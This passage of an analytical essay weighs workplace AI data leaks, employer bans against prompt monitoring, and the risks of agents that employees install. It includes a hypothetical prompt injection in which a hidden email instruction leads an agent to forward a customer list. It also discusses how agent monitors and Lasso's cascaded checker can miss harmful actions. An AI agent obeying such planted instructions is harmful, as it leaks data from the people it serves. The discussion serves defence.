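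Harmonic's figures are weaker evidence that shadow AI is the main route for sensitive data. Only 98,034 of the sensitive items, or 17%, went through personal or free accounts, and Watson reports that most went through tools the employer had provided. Sensitive prompts in personal accounts were about 0.4% of all prompts. The true share is probably higher, because Harmonic's customers already take security seriously and its extension cannot monitor private phones. LayerX's data, published in Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), show that 47% of all AI conversations at work, sensitive or not, took place in personal accounts.

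### From a flagged prompt to a loss

The press release with Harmonic's spring 2025 figures opens with the claim that organisations "are leaking data at a staggering rate". Later in the release, Harmonic's chief executive, Alastair Paterson, says that its software stopped the sensitive material from leaving customers' systems. If so, the figures count attempted leaks. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, likewise reports a 93% rise in employees *attempting* to upload sensitive data. Companies without such software may well let similar prompts through, but the figures do not measure that.

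Even a prompt that gets through usually does commercial damage only if the provider keeps the text, an outsider obtains it (through a breach, a stolen password or a model that repeats its training data), and the outsider recognises what it is and uses it. But if sending the text breaks a law or a contract, the harm is immediate.

One of the best-documented cases is from the Australian state of New South Wales. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a former contractor to the authority running a housing programme uploaded a spreadsheet of personal information to ChatGPT, according to the NSW Government's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*. Forensic analysts later confirmed that the spreadsheet held data on 2,031 people. The NSW Government's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* reports no evidence that a third party has seen the data or that anyone has put it online. The authority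 still had to pay for the investigation, contact the people affected and offer them support.

Municipal staff in the Dutch city of Eindhoven uploaded CVs, internal reports and documents about youth care to public AI sites in the autumn of 2025. *Is It Safe to Use ChatGPT for Work?* (Illingworth, 2026) cites Dutch press reports of more than 1,000 documents in one month. The council asked OpenAI to delete them, but by June 2026 OpenAI had not confirmed doing so. This supports Dror's point about losing control. However, the council discovered the uploads by checking a sample of its own outgoing traffic, so finding this leak did not require specialised AI software.

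Akamai describes a similar lapse at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, where an official put internal but unclassified documents into a public AI tool. Again, the report does not identify any outsider who used the documents.

Providers can also expose what they store. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reported that 302.ai, an AI service, had left 17.6 million files open to the internet, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Cybernews, which found the files, could not confirm that anyone had accessed them maliciously. An employee who had pasted a client contract into the service might have exposed it, and the employer would have had no reason to suspect it.

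None of these accounts shows a competitor or criminal profiting from what an employee typed into a chatbot. This is only modest reassurance, because such losses are hard to trace. A company that loses a bid rarely learns that its rival knew the price. Security Boulevard's *Massive Amounts of Sensitive Data Being Shared with GenAI Tools* (2026) warns that a breach may stay unknown for months or years. That is plausible, but it also means that nobody, including the companies that sell protection against these losses, can estimate them well.

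### A statistical machine

Dror spoke in September 2025 at AI 2025, a conference that the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist held in Tel Aviv. He told companies to check everything that goes into an AI system and everything that comes out. CTech quoted him as saying that the main thing to remember is that "this is a statistical machine".

A language model calculates how likely each possible next word is and usually picks among the likelier ones with some randomness. The same question can therefore produce different answers, and a fluent answer can be false. Lasso's researchers had seen a mild case of this when ChatGPT produced hypothetical contents for a repository it could not read. Someone who missed the caveat that the contents were hypothetical might have reported a leak that had not happened. The counts above leave out the risk of false answers, which checking can address. A company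 that acts on a wrong summary of a contract can lose money even if no data leaks.

Dror added that work passing through several stages can "go wrong or get off track". For example, if each of five steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

His advice also applies to Lasso's own filter, which is built on an AI model. A company that installs the filter should regularly have someone read a sample of the messages it let through, because its alerts cover only those it caught.

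## Banning AI tools or controlling their use: the dispute up to 2026

Dror's answer to leaks is to check each message, but employers can also ban the tools. Several large companies restricted chatbots in 2023. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023) reports that JPMorgan limited its staff's use of ChatGPT and that an Amazon lawyer warned employees not to share code with it. ITPro's *Almost a third of workers are covertly using AI at work* also names Apple among the companies that restricted chatbots.

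### Samsung's three years

Samsung Electronics is the best-known case. It had banned ChatGPT and then lifted the ban before it discovered that three engineers in its semiconductor division had entered confidential material into the tool. One pasted in source code from a semiconductor database, another asked for help with code for finding faulty equipment, and the third asked it to produce minutes of an internal meeting.

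On 1 May 2023 Samsung told staff at one of its biggest divisions to stop using generative AI. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that the ban covered company-owned computers, tablets and phones. Employees could still use chatbots on their own devices outside work if they entered no company information, Neowin reported. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reports that anyone who broke the security rules risked dismissal and that Samsung described the ban as temporary.

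According to The Japan Times (2023), the reason given in the memo was that text sent to such services is stored on outside servers, where Samsung would struggle to retrieve or delete it. Dror made much the same complaint a year later but drew the opposite conclusion.

Over the next three years Samsung steered staff towards Gauss, its own AI platform. According to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*, it then tried outside services with about 2,500 employees. On 12 June 2026 it opened ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude to the division that makes its phones and appliances. The chip division, where the 2023 leaks had happened, did not yet have a date for access, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). Nine days after the launch, OpenAI announced access for all Samsung Electronics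 staff in Korea, and for the phone and appliance division worldwide, in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell whether Samsung's ban failed, because the company published nothing about leaks or secret use while it was in force. The known leaks happened while ChatGPT was allowed. Opponents of bans can cite Samsung's decision to reverse the ban, but the company said it wanted to adopt AI faster and give staff a choice of tools. The products had also changed, since OpenAI did not sell an enterprise version of ChatGPT until August 2023. In May of that year, Samsung could not have bought the contract and administrative controls it has now.

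### What Dror and his colleagues say about blocking

In 2024 Dror told Eddy that a company can protect sensitive business flows "while letting their employees use the advantages of GenAI". He was arguing for more selective control, and did not say there that bans fail. His colleagues are blunter. Schulman said "Prohibition isn't viable" in a Lasso Security press release of February 2026. In 2025 Ben advised companies "Don't just block tools", and recommended that they publish a list of approved tools and their uses, train their staff, and monitor use.

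Lasso's product also blocks use, but one message at a time, and Dror himself described the shoe company's policy as "forbidding" designers to leak. The disagreement is therefore about what to forbid. Samsung banned the tool entirely, while Lasso leaves it available for any message it doesn't block.

### What employees say they would do

The usual argument against bans is that staff will keep using AI on their phones and in private accounts, where the security team can't see it. TechRadar's *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* makes this argument at length but offers no measurements of people switching to their phones after a block. A product manager at Nexthink, which sells software for monitoring how employees use technology, wrote the article.

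Opponents of bans often cite a survey by Software AG, a German software company. *Sunlight AI*, Lee's essay for the SANS Institute, says 48% of workers would not stop using AI even if their employer banned it. Software AG's press release (2024) gives the figure as 46%. The survey, conducted in September 2024, covered 6,000 people who work mainly at a desk or computer, 2,000 each in the United States, Britain and Germany. According to APMdigest's *Half of Employees Use Shadow AI*, a panel company supplied the respondents, and the sample matched the census by age.

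It is unclear whom the 46% describes. The press release applies the figure to workers in general, but the accompanying white paper, Software AG's *Chasing Shadows* (2024), refers to "half of these employees", meaning those who already use tools their company did not issue. If the white paper is right, and half of all workers use such tools, about 23% of the workforce would defy a ban.

It is also easy to say in an anonymous survey that you would defy a hypothetical ban. Some people who said they would carry on would probably stop if they were threatened with dismissal, though others may have hidden their intentions. Even taken at face value, the figure leaves about half of the people using unapproved tools who did not say they would continue. A ban that halved the use would be a considerable success by the standards of most security measures.

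The survey is more useful on motives. Of those who used their own tools, 53% said they preferred to choose for themselves and 33% said their IT department did not offer what they needed. An approved chatbot should satisfy many of those who lacked a suitable tool, but it may not persuade people who prefer to choose their own.

### What people did

Italy briefly banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023 over its handling of personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides users' locations, showed increased use of tools to bypass the block.

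Some of the programmers who recovered had probably got round the ban, but the search and Tor data cover the whole country, so they cannot show what those particular programmers did. Others may have recovered by going back to working as they had a few months earlier. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 developers, found that the effects of the ban differed with experience. According to the study, less experienced people also have trouble spotting ChatGPT's errors in complex tasks, so losing access need not harm everyone's work.

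OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT in some countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT in scientific preprints and found that its use was generally higher where it was prohibited. Prohibition is unlikely to be the cause, since scientists in those countries may, for example, need more help with their English. But the result shows that a block can fail badly when people want the tool and others sell ways around the block.

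Neither case involves an employer, who controls office computers and can dismiss people. The nearest evidence on employers comes from interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025). Eight participants worked at companies that forbade generative AI, and some of them admitted using it anyway. Three participants described using it on a personal laptop to protect themselves, and one, who sometimes supervised colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to other people's use. SiliconANGLE similarly reports that Katie Smith, a data analyst at a retail chain that blocked all generative AI sites, used a personal ChatGPT account to write work emails.

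So some people do what the opponents of bans predict. Eight people are too few to give a rate, and these eight may have had more to lose than most, since AI can spare a blind programmer a lot of awkward navigation between windows. This benefit is a separate reason for an employer to allow exceptions.

In *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, Bello and Hastings (2026) found, using a model, that prohibition without technical controls leaves a company's risk close to where it started. In the model, risk falls as the company adopts more of seven families of technical controls. The result covers only unenforced bans, because the model treats prohibition as a written rule with none of the seven, which gives it almost no way to reduce risk. Software that blocks AI websites is one of the seven, and it appears two levels above prohibition, among the measures that work.

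The productivity argument is also less settled than vendors suggest. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of Danish workers to official employment records. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, but the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours. Pay and hours are poor measures of how much work people do, so a company that bans the tools could still lose useful work.

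### When the employer supplies a tool

Among Danish workers in eleven occupations where chatbots are especially useful, only 6% faced an outright ban and 43% had an employer who encouraged use, according to RFBerlin's summary of the study. About 41% of workers used chatbots where the employer did nothing, compared with 93% where it encouraged use and provided both a company chatbot and training. Employers that did all three may have attracted staff keener to use chatbots, and higher total use does not necessarily mean less use of private accounts.

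Netskope, a security company that monitors cloud traffic, reported that the share of its customers' AI users who used personal AI apps fell from 78% to 47% in a year as more people received company accounts. The data ran from October 2024 to October 2025, according to TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026).

Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* gives more detailed figures for Europe. Personal use fell from 79% to 43% and company-managed use rose from 28% to 72%, while the share of people switching between the two rose from 7% to 15%. Digiworld takes the switching as a sign that the risk is changing form. But subtracting the switchers shows that the share of people using only personal apps fell from 72% to 28%, which is a large improvement.

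This is the best evidence for Dror's side of the argument, although it supports supplying accounts more directly than it supports filtering prompts. But Netskope cannot monitor private phones, so an employee who switched to one would appear to have stopped. Nine in ten of the organisations Netskope studied also block at least one AI app, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*, so some of the fall may be due to blocking.

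### When a ban makes sense

Most employers appear to combine the two approaches. SAS, an analytics software company, keeps a list of approved tools and promises quick decisions on new ones, but in March 2025 it was also blocking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and a handful of other services. SiliconANGLE reported that month that some government agencies and companies in regulated industries still banned ChatGPT outright. Companies seldom publish such rules, and named examples from 2026 are scarce. One is Samsung's chip division, at least until June 2026. OpenAI's announcement did not include the division's staff outside Korea.

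Even Lee, who argues for saying yes by default, would lock down medical records, customers' finances and trade secrets until the security team has found a safe way to use that data. A single leak of such data may break the law, and a filter with *PolicyGuard*'s error rate would let through about one sensitive message in thirty. A block is also sensible for a company that has nobody to read the alerts or needs a few months to negotiate a contract.

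Blocking a website has another advantage that Lasso's staff don't mention. It does not require the employer to read anyone's prompts.

The objection that a ban stops the security team from seeing how employees use AI applies mainly to companies that already monitor prompts, because they lose that view when staff switch to their phones. A company that never monitored prompts loses very little, and a ban may still stop its more cautious employees, though the company should not assume that all use has ended.

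### Agents that employees install

All of this concerns chatbots, which receive what people send them. AI agents can also take actions on a computer. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. *Detecting Shadow AI* stresses that agents run with the privileges of whoever started them. They can also leave behind scripts and scheduled tasks that the IT department has not approved either.

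Suppose a sales manager installs OpenClaw to deal with a crowded inbox. The agent can read the mail, open the customer database and send messages because the manager can. Then an email arrives with a hidden instruction to forward the customer list, and the agent follows it. The manager has not pasted anything into a chatbot, and in every system involved the activity looks like a legitimate user doing permitted things. Lasso's February release lists other dangers, including exposed passwords and agents that send spam in bulk.

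Schulman said "Prohibition isn't viable" about OpenClaw, but that claim is harder to defend for agents than for chatbots. An employee can retype a paragraph into a chatbot on a phone, but an agent on a private laptop usually cannot reach the company's database unless the employee signs in from that laptop. IT departments can also stop people from installing software on office computers. A ban on unapproved agents, backed by such controls, removes much of the access that makes them dangerous, though it does nothing about agents that run inside approved products.

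Some options are softer than a ban. When the detector in *Detecting Shadow AI* finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice and records that the employee has acknowledged it, but does not block the agent.

### Purpose, habit and cost

In the February 2026 release, Dror proposed judging agents by what they do. He said older tools look only at the content of a request or an answer, whereas Lasso's new product checks whether an action is "aligned with the agent's authorized purpose". The product also builds a "behavioral fingerprint" of each agent from its past activity and flags departures from that pattern. He gave the example of a marketing agent that suddenly starts to write code, which he called "often scope drift, not malice".

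The check covers the whole session. A customer service agent might extract a database through a long series of requests, each harmless on its own, and a filter that read them one at a time would allow them all. The software might detect the extraction by comparing the series with the agent's job and usual behaviour.

The idea is sensible for agents a company deploys itself, but it fits shadow AI less well, because an agent that an employee installed privately has no authorised purpose until somebody finds it and writes one. A new agent also has no history to compare with, and one that has misbehaved since its first day will look normal. General assistants are difficult too. The sales manager's agent sends email all day as part of its job, so the software would have to detect that this recipient and this attachment were unusual.

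One way to make such judgements is to have a second AI agent watch the first. In September 2026 Dror called this a great concept "unless you are the one paying the bill", according to Mitchell, and said it was "just not feasible" with millions of prompts and actions.

He gave no figures, but if one check by a large model costs a tenth of a cent, five million checks a day would cost $5,000, or about $1.8 million a year. If a cheap filter settled 95% of the cases first, the large model would cost about $91,000 a year. A company could also reserve the second agent for risky actions such as payments and deletions. Dror's objection is therefore strong against checking everything with a large model, but much weaker against using agents as overseers in general.

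In the same announcement, Lasso launched its own cheaper alternative, LEAP. It runs on ordinary processors, and Lasso says it decides whether to approve an action in under five milliseconds. LEAP passes harder cases to a second Lasso system that can consider a policy written in plain language. The saving depends on LEAP handling most cases alone, so if it wrongly approves a dangerous action, the second system, which is better equipped to catch the mistake, never checks it.
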